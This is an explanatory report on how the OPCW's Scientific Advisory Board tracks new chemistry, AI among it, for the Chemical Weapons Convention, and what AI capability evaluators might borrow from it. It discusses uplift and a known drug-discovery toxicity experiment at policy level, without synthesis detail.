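# How treaty scientific advisory bodies track emerging technology, and what AI evaluators can borrow

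## What is the Chemical Weapons Convention, and why does it have a scientific board?

The Chemical Weapons Convention (the Convention) is an international treaty that bans chemical weapons, requires its members to destroy any they have, and lets inspectors check that they comply. It came into force on 29 April 1997. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, implements the Convention and has 193 member states. The encyclopedia article *Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* lists the four United Nations members that do not belong to it: Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan. Since 1998 the OPCW has had a panel of independent scientists, the Scientific Advisory Board (the Board), which follows developments in chemistry and related fields and reports on what they mean for the Convention.

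Diplomats finished the Convention's text in September 1992. *Constructive ambiguity, or the insertion of science review in the CWC*, an article on the disarmament blog The Trench, explains why they could agree on checks that would have been impossible to agree on twenty years earlier. The cold war had ended, a 1987 missile treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union had opened the way to on-site inspection, and the widespread use of chemical weapons in the Iran–Iraq war had made the matter urgent.

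### The ban and the lists

According to the OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, the treaty bans far more than the poison-filled shells and bombs that most people picture when they think of a chemical weapon.

The wider definition is in Article II. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, permanently harm or temporarily incapacitate people or animals through its action on life processes. Toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them count as chemical weapons unless their holder intends them for a permitted purpose and their type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, law enforcement, and military uses that don't involve poisoning people. Under this rule, called the general purpose criterion, the treaty lists the permitted purposes and bans all others.

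Whether a toxic chemical counts as a weapon under the treaty depends on its intended use. The treaty allows waterworks to disinfect with chlorine and factories to use it in large quantities. Chlorine is also a choking agent, which makes the lungs fill with fluid, though it appears on none of the treaty's lists. An army that puts it into a bomb has a chemical weapon and has broken the treaty, even if it never uses the bomb. The OPCW's Director-General noted in the *Response to the Report of the Thirty-Ninth Session* (2025) that attackers have used chlorine as a weapon many times. Tear gas is a milder example, since police may use it on a crowd but soldiers may not use it as a method of warfare.

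A rule based on purpose is hard to enforce because inspectors can't observe purpose directly, and much of ordinary industry handles toxic chemicals. To help inspectors know which sites to visit, the negotiators attached three lists, called schedules, of chemicals that members must declare and open to inspection. Schedule 1 is for chemicals with little or no peaceful use. Under the OPCW (2019) guidelines, the case for listing a chemical there is stronger if someone has developed, made, stockpiled or used it as a weapon, or if it closely resembles a chemical already on the list. Schedule 2 is for chemicals that pose a significant risk but have legitimate uses on a modest scale, and Schedule 3 is for those that industry may make in bulk. Controls are tightest for Schedule 1 and loosest for Schedule 3.

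The three schedules are a guide for verification, not the ban itself. Article II describes the chemicals in them as "identified for the application of verification measures", and a chemical that appears in none of them can still be a chemical weapon.

Verification starts with each member declaring to the OPCW any chemical weapons it holds, any plants it has had for making them since 1946, and the industrial sites that handle scheduled chemicals above set amounts. Members also report larger plants that make unlisted organic chemicals. Neither industrial requirement covers chlorine, which is unscheduled and is an element rather than an organic chemical. Inspectors then visit and compare the declaration with what they find. A member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection, and the OPCW can investigate an alleged attack. Samples go to designated laboratories outside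 the organisation. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a handbook for student delegates, describes how these laboratories keep their status by taking part in proficiency tests. The tests grade them on their analysis of samples with undisclosed contents.

All this depends heavily on members making truthful declarations on time, which they do not always do. In May 1998, a year after the treaty came into force, 26 per cent of the initial declarations were still missing, according to a review of OPCW business printed with Lawand's *The Scientific Advisory Board* (June 1998). The same review found that 21 of the 41 governments on the OPCW's Executive Council had not yet submitted their implementing laws, even as they urged other members to move faster. Concealment is a more serious failing. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical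 Weapons* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs found in Syria, part of a stock that the Assad government had never declared.

### Who runs the treaty

*Article VIII* of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives the OPCW three organs. The highest is the Conference of the States Parties, where every member has a seat and one vote. It meets once a year, adopts the budget, elects the Executive Council and appoints the Director-General. It tries to decide matters of substance by consensus. If that fails, the chair puts off the vote for 24 hours to look for a compromise. After that, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide.

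The Executive Council handles business between Conferences. Its 41 members serve for two years, and each region gives some of its seats to the countries with the largest chemical industries. Decisions of substance require the votes of two-thirds of all members. Suspected violations come to the Council first, and it can take the most serious ones to the United Nations General Assembly and Security Council.

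The Technical Secretariat is the staff, including the inspectors. The Director-General runs it for a four-year term, renewable once, and may not take instructions from any government. Sabrina Dallafior currently holds the post.

About every five years the Conference also holds a special session, called the Review Conference, to assess how well the treaty is working. Paragraph 22 of Article VIII requires these reviews to "take into account any relevant scientific and technological developments". The Board has written a scientific report for each of the five Review Conferences so far, the latest in May 2023.

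The Board's legal basis is in two other paragraphs of the article. Paragraph 21(h) requires the Conference to review scientific developments that could affect the treaty and to direct the Director-General to establish a board of independent experts. The Board's stated purpose is to enable the Director-General "to render specialized advice" to the Conference, the Council or individual member states. Read literally, this means the scientists advise the Director-General, who then advises the governments. Under paragraph 45, the Director-General appoints the Board's members for their expertise after consulting the member states, and they serve as individuals, not as national representatives. The Director-General may also create temporary working groups of scientific experts to study one subject for a fixed period and report on it.

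Neither paragraph gives the Board power to decide anything. Kathleen Lawand, a legal officer at the OPCW in its first year, saw an advantage in routing the Board's advice through the Director-General. Because the Director-General may not take orders from governments, this arrangement gives the scientists some protection from the political organs.

### How the Board got into the treaty

France proposed a scientific council in 1987, during the negotiations in Geneva. It worried that new science would overtake the treaty, especially the system for checking compliance. In an April 1989 paper, it argued that scientists have "a universal calling" and can rise above differences of culture and national interest to give an objective assessment.

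Lawand did not quite accept this flattering view of scientists. She pointed out that findings have economic and political consequences and give power to whoever can use them. For *Truth, science and chemical weapons* (Smallwood, 2023), a 2010 doctoral thesis that the University of Sussex reposted in 2023, Smallwood spent an extended placement inside the OPCW and interviewed people involved. Smallwood found that science often became political there, as governments used it to speed policy up, slow it down or change the subject. A scientific board can still be useful, but its independence has to come from how people set it up, because having a doctorate doesn't make a member independent.

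In Geneva, though, the French idea met no fundamental objection, partly because it was so vague. As the talks went on and proposals grew more concrete, the vagueness became deliberate. The Trench, drawing on Smallwood, describes the method as "constructive ambiguity", in which negotiators chose words that each delegation could read in its own way. They left open whether the Director-General or the member states would control the Board. *The Role of the Scientific Community Within the Context of the Convention*, an unsigned draft of about 1994 from the Preparatory Commission for the OPCW, which prepared the organisation's launch, called paragraph 45 "convoluted" and attributed this to the negotiators' disagreements.

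The ambiguity caused problems later, when the Preparatory Commission tried and failed to write terms of reference for the Board between 1993 and 1997. Once the treaty was in force, its members had a legal duty to create the Board, and a facilitator took over the consultations.

The last point to settle was who would sit on the Board. Developing countries feared that rich countries would fill the posts if they went to people with access to the newest science, so they wanted a fair share for each region. Developed countries called this an attempt to politicise the Board. The compromise, which the Conference adopted in December 1997, let the Director-General choose twenty members, considering both expertise and "a fair distribution of appointments from the regions". The treaty had made it optional for governments to submit lists of experts, but under the new terms the Director-General had to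 choose from the governments' nominees.

By mid-April 1998 governments had nominated 87 people, but the Director-General had to ask for more because the nominees included too few experts in many relevant fields and too few "genuinely eminent persons".

The Board held its first session in September 1998. The Conference had already asked it to advise on when member states must declare production of ricin, a plant toxin on Schedule 1, and to draw up guidelines for judging new inspection technology. The current terms of reference, in the OPCW's *Scientific Advisory Board* (2004), provide for 25 Board members, up from 20.

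### What the lists leave out

Chlorine is a well-known gap in the schedules, but a chemical that nobody has thought of yet is harder to deal with. The general purpose criterion bans such a chemical from the moment someone makes it as a weapon, but the system for checking compliance can still go out of date. No member will have declared the new chemical, inspectors have no particular reason to look for it, and a laboratory that receives a sample may have nothing to compare it with.

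The Preparatory Commission's draft addressed this problem. Its anonymous writer wanted those overseeing the treaty to "anticipate the risks inherent in the appearance of new substances", but doubted that the Secretariat could do it alone. The Director-General would be busy with verification, leaving a handful of staff to keep up with the scientific literature, which itself lags behind the research. People outside the Secretariat who were close to the laboratories would have to track new developments.

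Adding chemicals to the Convention's schedules helps, but it is slow, and the Board cannot start the process. As Lawand noted, only member states can propose a change, and the Board may then advise on it. Even after chemicals are listed, too little may be known about them. In the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2023), the Board complained that a lack of available information on the newest entries in Schedule 1 was hampering verification and protection.

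Some chemicals are poor candidates for a list. Many pesticides, for example, are toxic enough to hurt large numbers of people, but the world's food supply depends on them. In a 2025 response to the Board, the Director-General asked it to study the concerns about pesticides and report to the next Review Conference. A standing board can do the same for any other dangerous chemical that is too useful to control tightly.

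The speed of discovery also matters. A list can keep up if new poisons turn up once a decade. In its 2023 report, the Board advised close monitoring of how easily and quickly people could use artificial intelligence to design toxic chemicals that are not on any schedule and work out how to make them.

### The same problem in AI testing

The OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* points out that chemical weapons could re-emerge through a state programme, a terrorist group or a lone individual, and that some could be made in a domestic setting. According to the OPCW Director-General, whether any of these people succeed depends on intent, knowledge, capability and access to materials and equipment. An AI model can supply knowledge, and it may add to capability by guiding someone through work they could not otherwise have managed, but it does not provide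 the materials.

Uplift is the extra ability to make or use a weapon that a person gains from an AI system, compared with what they could do without it. A model that repeats what any library holds gives little uplift, even if its answers look alarming, while one that gets a novice past the point where they would have given up gives a lot. In this report, an AI evaluator is anyone who tests models for dangerous capabilities of this sort, whether a team inside the company that built the model, a government institute or an independent group.

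AI evaluators have a similar problem with lists. They worry about a model helping with any weapon, but they can only run a finite set of tests, written in advance with particular dangers in mind. A model can pass every test and still help someone whose plan the test writers never considered.

The OPCW responded to that problem by setting up a permanent group of outside scientists, which has a legal basis and regularly presents to governments. AI evaluators have no treaty and no Conference to report to, so they could not simply copy this arrangement. Could they still use a similar body, and if so, who would have to consider its advice?

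## How does the Board keep watch on science?

The Board keeps up with science mostly through briefings. About once a year, its members meet in The Hague for four or five days, hear from outside researchers and OPCW staff, and agree on a report to the Director-General. Between sessions, smaller groups study single subjects in more depth. Every five years, the Board brings this work together for the Review Conference.

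### The members

Under the OPCW's *Terms of Reference of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2011), the Director-General picks the Board's 25 members from governments' nominees. Members serve for three years and can stay for a second term. They may come from universities, research institutes, chemical companies, or defence and military organisations, and the Director-General should prefer people who know how the Convention works.

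Many of the Board's members come from defence. The OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at Its Thirty-Ninth Session* (2025) lists the 23 members who took part that April. At least nine gave a defence or military institution as their affiliation, including the Swedish Defence Research Agency and the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Six came from universities. Catharina Müller-Buschbaum worked for the consulting company Accenture, and nobody came from a chemical manufacturer.

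Although members serve as individuals, many work for governments, and a defence ministry's chemist may find it hard to set the ministry's interests aside. But people outside defence laboratories rarely work with nerve agents, so a board without these chemists would know much less about its subject.

The rules of procedure handle conflicts of interest mainly through disclosure. Members must tell the Director-General about any activity that could affect their impartiality or the appearance of it, and must report any conflict they know a colleague has. The Director-General then informs the rest of the Board and can ask the member to give up the activity or stop taking part. The Board meets in private, and its members sign secrecy agreements. They must send any formal message to a member state through the Secretariat, so they can't bypass the Director-General if they think the organisation is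 ignoring them.

The Board's membership has been changing quickly. Five people joined in January 2024, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at Its Thirty-Eighth Session* (2024), and four more joined a year later. Another seven members, including the chair, Imee Su Martinez, were due to leave at the end of 2025. If the Director-General filled all seven seats, as many as 16 of the 25 members would have started 2026 with two years' experience or less on the Board. New members bring more recent scientific knowledge, but they also have to write the next Review Conference report, and most of them were not on the Board for the last one.

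### Sessions and speakers

The Board has to meet once a year, and the Director-General can call extra meetings. The chair drafts the agenda in consultation with the Director-General, who can add any subject within the Board's remit. OPCW staff report on their work, including at the laboratory and on the missions in Syria and Ukraine, so Board members know what the organisation needs.

Ten outside speakers addressed the April 2025 session, up from seven the year before. Michael Weller, of Germany's federal institute for materials research, described scattering paper sensors like confetti over a contaminated area. The paper changes colour where it touches the chemical, and a drone photographs it. Michael Schmuker, of the University of Hertfordshire, had built an electronic nose that can tell smells apart after 20 to 50 milliseconds of exposure.

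Members then questioned the speakers, pointing out that Schmuker's wind tunnel contained no trees or buildings and that the nose's machine-learning model had been trained only on indoor conditions. When Fabiana Arduini, of the University of Rome Tor Vergata, presented cheap printed sensors for nerve and mustard agents, they asked why so few of the many laboratory prototypes had led to devices in the field. This questioning may be the most valuable part of the day, because researchers presenting their own inventions tend to dwell on what works.

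However, a session covers the subjects on its agenda rather than surveying science systematically, so a development that neither the members nor the Secretariat thought to include can wait another year. In April 2025, half of the ten speakers talked about detecting chemicals or making them visible. Only one, Nadya Peek of the University of Washington, focused on how cheap, home-built automation could make laboratory techniques available to more people.

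Volunteers from the Board draft the session report, and the whole Board adopts it by consensus. If members can't agree on a recommendation, the report has to reflect the minority's view. Arias, then Director-General, argued in the OPCW's *Response to the Report of the Thirty-Eighth Session* (2024) that this work matters most to countries with limited resources of their own for following science.

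Workshops allow more time for one subject. In June 2022 the Board and outside partners held two workshops, one on AI-assisted chemistry and one on changes in the chemical industry. Board members also took part in a December 2024 workshop run by the OPCW's inspectors on equipment they could take on missions. Members also go to scientific conferences and to Spiez CONVERGENCE, a series of workshops in Switzerland on how chemistry and biology are merging.

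### Working groups and written questions

When a subject needs months of work, the Director-General gives a temporary working group a written mandate with a question and a deadline. A Board member chairs the group, and the Director-General can add outside experts suggested by governments, the Board or individual members.

At the end of its work, the group sends its report to the Board's chair, with a copy to the Director-General. The Board reviews the report and can comment on it, but must attach it to its own annual report "without modification". This sensible rule lets the Board disagree with the specialists but prevents it from quietly toning down their findings.

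Chemical forensics is the study of how traces in a sample can reveal where and how somebody made a chemical. The working group on the subject had two years and planned six meetings. Its history also shows that one study can be slow to lead to the next. An earlier group on investigative science, which finished in December 2019, had pointed out the need for better forensic methods. The Board's 2023 report called for an in-depth review of one of them, chemical profiling, and the Director-General set up the chemical forensics group late that year, almost four years after the earlier group finished.

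The group on AI had a tighter schedule because its subject was moving so fast. It had one year, starting in January 2025, with three full meetings and shorter ones every two weeks. The OPCW publishes an account of each full meeting. *Summary of the Third Meeting* (OPCW, 2025) came out in December for a meeting in September. The group's final report, OPCW (2026), followed in March 2026, 22 months after the Board first recommended a group on AI.

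The Director-General can also put a written question to the Board and get an answer between sessions. From 2014 to 2017 the Board answered questions on at least four subjects, including the treatment of people exposed to chemical agents, the storage of samples, and riot control agents such as tear gas. The pace then dropped, and the OPCW report to the 2023 Review Conference counts only one completed request since the previous conference, on new types of nerve agents. Arias may have found another way to ask, because his written responses to the Board's session reports contained many requests.

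### The report to the Review Conference

For its 2023 five-yearly report, the Board drew on 21 meetings and workshops, which produced 19 reports and 227 presentations and briefings. The combined attendance was 546 people from 50 member states, though people who came to several meetings may be counted more than once. The Board also used scientific papers, patents, its four earlier reports and its members' knowledge.

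The members divided the subjects among subgroups. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at Its Thirty-Sixth Session* (2022), the subgroups met during the September 2022 session, and the whole Board then reviewed every recommendation to make sure all members agreed. Governments received the result in February 2023, less than three months before the conference.

The report is hard to check because the Board removed all references to scientific literature and other open sources, "for clarity". The OPCW "may" give member states a version with references if they ask, but it makes no such offer to anyone else.

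The report leaves out the underlying science to make it clearer, which is a real loss in a document whose authority rests on science. For instance, it recommends looking further into dried blood spots as an alternative to storing blood in tubes. An outside toxicologist who doubts this can't tell whether the Board relied on one small trial or twenty large ones, how old the trials were, or whether the Board overlooked a study that found the opposite.

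Readers can recover some of the evidence by going back through several years of the Board's session reports, which have footnotes with links to papers. The Board has also been trying to publish a version of the 2023 report in a scientific journal. In May 2024 its chair, Günter Povoden, warned that little time was left to do this while the material was still current. By April 2025 the Board had chosen a journal, *Pure and Applied Chemistry*, but was still looking for members to help with the article.

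The next report should be ready by early autumn 2027. The Board decided in 2024 to keep the overall structure of the last one, and has since been mapping possible subjects and debating which have changed enough to include.

### One cycle, from April to July 2025

The Board's 39th session ended on 4 April 2025 with three sets of recommendations. One was a list of seven subjects for workshops before the next Review Conference:

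- cheap and reliable chemical detectors
- medical preparedness for incidents with toxic chemicals
- chemicals that act on the central nervous system
- the chemicals that member states added to the schedules in 2019
- the science behind possible further changes to the schedules
- portable ways of destroying small amounts of chemical agents
- the diagnosis and treatment of poisoning by biological toxins

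The Board also suggested a follow-up to the December equipment workshop to look at how well off-the-shelf instruments perform and how much rough handling they can take. It wanted the Secretariat to recruit more people who understood emerging technologies.

Arias replied on 10 June in a note to the Executive Council. He supported all seven workshop subjects, though only "where possible", and singled out detectors, medical preparedness and chemicals acting on the nervous system as particularly useful. He gave no dates or budget. He welcomed the Board's involvement in the Secretariat's thinking on equipment but did not mention the follow-up workshop.

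His answer on staff was even vaguer, and it is hard to tell whether he accepted the recommendation. He wrote in the OPCW response that it "dovetails with this focus", meaning the attention the organisation was already giving to science and technology.

The Board has repeatedly asked for workshops on the chemicals added in 2019. It did so in its 2023 report and again in May 2024. Arias responded in July 2024 that he was interested in "a topical workshop or some other mechanism" for sharing information. By the time the Board asked again in April 2025, scientists had published more about these chemicals, and the Board now saw value in compiling that work to find the remaining gaps. Arias did not include the subject among the three he singled out.

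Arias also gave the Board new work. Besides studying pesticides for the next Review Conference report, he wanted the Board to look closely at the agricultural drones and sprayers that spread them. He asked it to give more attention to cheap detectors that many countries could use, and to "out-of-the-box" techniques like those an American government laboratory uses to make invisible vapours visible. He also asked it to be ready to advise on Syria and Ukraine.

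The Executive Council met from 8 to 11 July. According to the OPCW's *Report of the 109th Session of the Executive Council* (2025), the Council received the Board's report and "noted" Arias's response. The two-sentence entry records no decision. Under a separate item, the Secretariat briefed the Council on the AI working group, and China, India and Morocco were among the countries that spoke.

The Council does act on technical matters when it has a decision to make. At the same session, it adopted three decisions on which data to add to or remove from the OPCW's database for identifying chemicals. The Board addressed its recommendations to the Director-General, and most concerned workshops, so the Council had little to vote on. The process was fairly quick, taking 14 weeks from the end of the Board's session to the end of the Council's. Its weak point was the June response, in which Arias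 could welcome a proposal without committing to a date or a sum of money.

### Time, money and missing expertise

The members do this work "outside their regular jobs and positions", according to *The Provision and Adoption of Scientific Advice* (2024). The OPCW covers travel and daily expenses for one meeting a year, but the Conference's funding decision does not provide for a fee. The Secretariat supplies administrative and technical support, and one of its staff, Peter Hotchkiss, served as the Board's secretary in 2025.

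The same OPCW decision requires the Board to hold any other meetings "at no cost to the OPCW", so extra sessions, working groups and workshops need outside funding, usually from a government. The European Union paid for the two workshops in June 2022 and for a working group on biological toxins. In 2025 the Board thanked the European Union and the United States for funding its groups on AI and chemical forensics. Mexico and the Philippines had recently paid into the Board's trust fund.

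This gives donors some influence over what the Board studies in depth, even if they never edit the reports. It also means that the OPCW's main study of AI depended on two donors being willing to pay for it. As a modest safeguard, members must tell the Director-General each year who paid for them to attend extra meetings and working groups, but the rules don't require the OPCW to publish the answers.

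The pandemic disrupted the Board's meetings. After its June 2019 session, the Board did not meet again until September 2020, when it held a two-day session over Microsoft Teams (OPCW, 2020). About three years passed before members gathered in The Hague again. The working group on biological toxins held its first four meetings remotely.

Even so, the Board held eight sessions between September 2020 and September 2022, compared with one a year since. The approaching Review Conference probably explains part of the difference, but video calls are also cheap, which matters because the Board is guaranteed travel money for only one meeting. Members who can't travel can still join by video, but at the 2024 and 2025 sessions, only those there in person took part in the private meeting that elected the chair.

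The Secretariat also lacked specialists in some of the fields the Board was watching. In May 2024 the Board recommended that the Secretariat hire experts in areas such as AI and synthetic biology, or borrow them from other institutions on short secondments. The Board favoured secondments because they are quick and flexible. The OPCW could bring in a specialist when a technology became important, without creating a permanent post it might not need a few years later.

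In his written response that July, Arias accepted the Board's proposal for an AI working group but did not mention secondments. The Board's broader request for staff in April 2025 got the "dovetails" reply. A month after that, Arias gave a more concrete answer in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 109th Session* (2025). He told the Council that the Secretariat planned to "repurpose existing resources" to pay for new expertise in AI and other emerging technologies, at no extra cost overall.

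He said this while presenting a draft budget for 2026 and 2027 that already had to cover inflation, the remaining work in Syria and an increase in industry inspections from 200 to 241 a year. He did not say how many experts the Secretariat would hire, whether any would come on secondment, or which existing activity would lose funding to pay for them.

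## What has the Board said about synthesis, computing and AI, and how early?

The Board was early, or about on time, in noticing most new ways of designing and making chemicals. In April 2018 it mentioned that AI might help people find ways of making toxic chemicals, four years before an experiment with a drug-discovery model showed how easily such software could be misused. It was less reliable at judging how dangerous each technology was, and it rarely tried to predict when the danger would arrive.

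The Board's last three reports to Review Conferences came out in October 2012, April 2018 and February 2023. Members also hear about new science at sessions and workshops between these reports, so they may have known about a development well before it appeared in one.

### Making chemicals with living things

In 2012 the main subject was the convergence of chemistry and biology. Chemists were learning to build molecules that had come only from living things, and biologists were learning to engineer microbes to produce chemicals. The Convention bans toxic chemicals used as weapons however they are made, but a plant that uses engineered microbes may not look much like the chemical plants inspectors know.

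The Board had a temporary working group on convergence from November 2011. In February 2012 the OPCW, the US National Academy of Sciences and an international chemists' union held a workshop at Spiez in Switzerland, which the Board drew on for the OPCW report that October. The Board's chair presented the report to governments in March 2013, and the remarks the OPCW published began with convergence. The Board had also recommended that the treaty phrase "produced by synthesis", which helps decide which plants members must declare, should cover biological processes too.

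The working group started early, seven months before the June 2012 paper that showed how to use CRISPR, part of a bacterial defence system, as a gene-editing tool.

In the OPCW report of April 2018, the Board wrote that industry's use of biological production for bulk and fine chemicals had "fallen short of predictions made at the Third Review Conference". The science worked, but oil had become cheap, so making the same chemicals from petroleum cost less. Companies did adopt biological methods for expensive products sold in small amounts, such as flavours and fragrances. Scientists may be well placed to judge whether a process works, but that expertise doesn't help them forecast oil prices, which can affect whether industry adopts the process.

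In October 2017, the Board and its partners held a workshop in Zagreb on trends in chemical production, and the 2018 report gave another reason for slow adoption. A new medicine typically takes 10 to 15 years to reach the market, so drug companies avoid production methods that would add years of checks. They tend to introduce a new method along with a new product, because changing how they make an existing product means validating it again.

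The Board was fairly unconcerned about weapons risks in 2018. It knew of nobody who had made a nerve or blister agent biologically, and it rated the threat from people synthesising toxins as low, partly because there were easier ways to get them. One of its examples was a yeast that researchers had engineered to produce opioids. They had to add genes from several poppy plants, a bacterium and a mouse, and the yeast still produced no opioids under beer-brewing conditions.

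The Board also called the view that synthetic biology reduces the need for skill "somewhat misleading". It said a genetic engineering laboratory could do without some traditional skills but needed new ones to take full advantage of the technology. However, the Board cautioned that somebody who wanted to break the treaty might not need the scale or quality that industry does.

Five years later, the Board's tone had changed, and it wrote in the OPCW report of February 2023 that the technical barriers to designing and synthesising dangerous biological material "are falling quickly". It pointed to cheaper services, student competitions and amateur biology groups, which it thought had made professional knowledge and skills easy to find.

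The Board may have been right to change its mind, since biotechnology changes a lot in five years. But it didn't revisit its earlier argument that new methods require new skills, or explain why that argument no longer held. Cheaper materials and more amateurs don't show whether an amateur can finish a difficult project. The published version has no references, so readers outside member governments couldn't easily look up the evidence.

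The Board's recommendations changed much less than its tone. In 2018 it recommended keeping biological production under review, and in 2023 it recommended that the OPCW "continue to investigate" how synthetic biology might affect inspections.

### Small reactors and 3D printers

In continuous flow chemistry, pumps push ingredients through narrow channels where they react, instead of a worker mixing a batch in a vessel. Only a little material reacts at any moment, which makes the process safer. By 2018, industry was using large flow systems, and researchers were connecting small ones to make several medicines with the same equipment.

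In 2018 the Board was concerned that somebody could use a small flow system to make chemical agents in a space that is easy to hide. It also said this concern shouldn't be exaggerated, because the systems could leak or clog and ordinary laboratory glassware also takes up little room. Comparing a new tool with what people could already use is the right way to think about uplift, though the Board didn't use that word.

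In 2023 the Board left out the comparison with glassware. It warned that the safety and higher yields of flow reactors could help non-state groups carry out hazardous reactions and make toxic materials on a large scale. It also described a robot that combined flow chemistry with AI planning and had made 15 molecules of medical interest. The robot was a real advance, but making medicinal molecules in a specialist laboratory is quite different from a non-state group making a weapon. The Board also thought that mobile flow systems could help the OPCW destroy chemical agents where it found them.

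The Board's view of additive manufacturing, or 3D printing, developed more steadily. In 2018 it called the technology "excellent for fast prototyping" and saw no advantage in using it to prepare chemicals directly. But it noted that printers could make laboratory equipment, including flow reactors, and that this "may decrease the barrier to setting up illicit or clandestine laboratories".

By 2023 many industries were using 3D printing in routine production. According to the OPCW, only experts could make good flow reactors before 2016, but people could now print small ones easily and affordably. The Board had therefore raised the matter within about two years of the change, which is quick for a group that reports to a Review Conference every five years.

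Its advice also became more practical. In 2018 it recommended further monitoring, and in 2023 it told the Secretariat to consult experts and keep in touch with the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Wassenaar Arrangement, two groups of governments that coordinate export controls. By then the European Union had put some 3D printing equipment on its export control list, so the Board was following governments on this point.

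### Databases

The Board first wanted computers to help keep track of chemicals. Some entries in the schedules cover whole families of chemicals, and many include the registry numbers that chemists use as labels. In 2018 the Board advised using a chemical's structure to decide whether the schedules cover it, rather than relying on these numbers alone, because one chemical can have several numbers. It had given much the same advice in 2008.

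Software can compare chemical structures as well as registry numbers. An agenda item at the Board's June 2022 session covered expanding the schedules and using cheminformatics, which uses computers to store, search and compare chemical structures (OPCW, 2022). By then, the Board had known about the weakness of registry numbers for at least 14 years.

The Board had also been following the use of computers to predict how chemicals behave. The OPCW agenda for October 2016 included computational chemistry as a tool for studying chemical warfare agents. A calculation is much safer than an experiment with a nerve agent. The Board explained in 2018 that calculations could reduce the number of such experiments, though laboratories might still have to confirm the results.

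The 2018 report also covered "Big Data", the analysis of very large collections of information. The Board thought it might help monitor chemical supply chains and networks of sensors, if the data were good enough. The Board asked the Secretariat to consider whether it had enough expertise in informatics and AI, and was still asking for specialists in 2024 and 2025.

By 2023 researchers were training AI on databases. The Board gave three reasons for AI's growth in chemistry: larger libraries of small molecules, algorithms that could learn from them, and more computing power. Drug companies were using virtual screening to check millions of molecules on a computer before testing the promising ones in a laboratory. Researchers had built a model to predict the toxicity and other properties of more than 10,000 variants of chemicals newly added to Schedule 1. The Board hoped this would help with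 protection and decontamination, since little information about those chemicals was available.

In the same report, the Board warned that data in organic chemistry were still limited, and that predictions about how to make a molecule were only as good as the databases behind them. A model can therefore look impressive on well-studied chemicals but be unreliable on unfamiliar ones, which would include new weapons.

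### AI in the 2018 and 2023 reports

A workshop in Rio de Janeiro in July 2017 covered emerging technologies, and the OPCW agenda for March 2018 had an item called "Modern concepts and tools for synthetic design". In April 2018, the Board's report to the Review Conference had ten paragraphs on Big Data, informatics and AI.

Most of what the Board wrote there about AI was hopeful. It said AI could match a sample to others in a database, or recognise munitions in a photograph from an inspection. It listed predicting toxicity, discovering new chemicals and designing synthesis routes among AI's uses in chemistry. In one sentence, it noted that AI could also "enable access to procedures for production of toxic chemicals". It recommended that the Secretariat keep monitoring the field.

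The Board's warning was early for the particular risk it had in mind. Chemists had used AI since the 1950s, and the OPCW report of 2023 dates the surge in publications to 2015, about three years before the warning. But the report also describes rapid progress, in the three years before it was published, in using machine learning for retrosynthesis, which means working backwards from a target molecule to simpler starting materials and feasible reactions. The Board wrote its warning about two years before that period.

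It was also only one sentence in an 83-page report, so a diplomat could easily have missed it. The Board didn't discuss who would benefit, how much help they would get, or what evidence would justify doing more than monitoring.

In its 2023 report, the Board called AI a "highly disruptive cross-cutting technology" and gave informatics and AI 23 paragraphs. It had better evidence by then. In early 2022, a drug that AI had discovered and designed entered its first clinical trial after less than 30 months of work. Start-ups and universities had built laboratory robots that used AI. In retrosynthesis, an algorithm had found more than 46,000 examples of a tactic in which chemists first make a molecule more complicated to simplify it later. Until recently, machine learning had catalogued only 500.

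The Board's wording on risk had also become stronger, from "dual-use potential" in 2018 to "significant potential to be weaponised". The Board wanted the Secretariat to look at how easily and quickly new poisons could be designed, and whether robots could automate both design and production. (The Board's working group on AI assessed automated laboratories again in 2026.) The Board also recommended using AI to strengthen inspections and to help find medical treatments for people exposed to chemical weapons.

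In all this, the Board was still only asking the OPCW to monitor and consider. The same report suggested temporary working groups on chemicals that act on the central nervous system and on chemical profiling, but not on AI. The Board asked for an AI group fifteen months later, in May 2024. It had noticed AI early but took about six years to decide that the subject needed its own group.

### The drug-discovery model that looked for poisons

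Drug developers use AI to predict which molecules will be toxic so that they can discard them early. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that when they set a commercial drug-discovery model to favour toxicity instead of avoiding it, the model generated tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic.

This was good evidence about design. A tool that a company had built for medicine could produce a very long list of candidate poisons, and the most important change was to what the researchers asked it to look for. The ability to recognise toxicity also makes such a model useful for finding safe drugs, so developers can't simply remove it.

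The experiment was done entirely on a computer. It did not test whether anyone could make the proposed molecules, whether they would be as toxic as predicted, or whether they would survive storage or work as weapons. Many drugs that look promising on a computer fail before they reach patients, and there is no reason to think poisons would be exempt from such failures.

The Board described the experiment in one sentence of the 2023 OPCW report, which doesn't name the researchers, though the description fits. The Board said the model had generated "large numbers of chemical structures with properties similar to known CWAs", meaning chemical warfare agents. This slightly overstates the result, because the properties were only predicted. In 2018 the Board had insisted on "separating technological possibility from demonstrated technological capability". By that standard, the researchers had demonstrated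 that they could design such structures, but had shown only that harm was possible.

There are good reasons not to be very alarmed by the study. In 2018 the Board noted that every chemical then on Schedule 1 had been publicly known for more than 35 years. Someone who wants a chemical weapon doesn't need to invent a new one, and a longer list of candidates doesn't help someone who can't make the known ones. The predictions also deserve some doubt. The Board noted in 2023 that regulators did not yet give the newest machine-learning models for toxicity the same recognition as older, better-tested methods. If regulators hesitate to rely on such a model to show that a chemical is safe, its predictions that other chemicals are deadly need checking too.

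Novelty does matter for verification, however, because inspectors and laboratories won't be ready for a chemical that software has only recently proposed. A government with skilled chemists and a secret weapons programme could gain from that, but a novice would gain much less, because design was never the main obstacle. The Board was right to include the experiment, and did so quickly, but it should have distinguished between these two kinds of user.

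### Large language models

The February 2023 report doesn't discuss large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The closest it comes is a remark that chemistry could benefit from progress in other uses of machine learning, "such as natural language processing".

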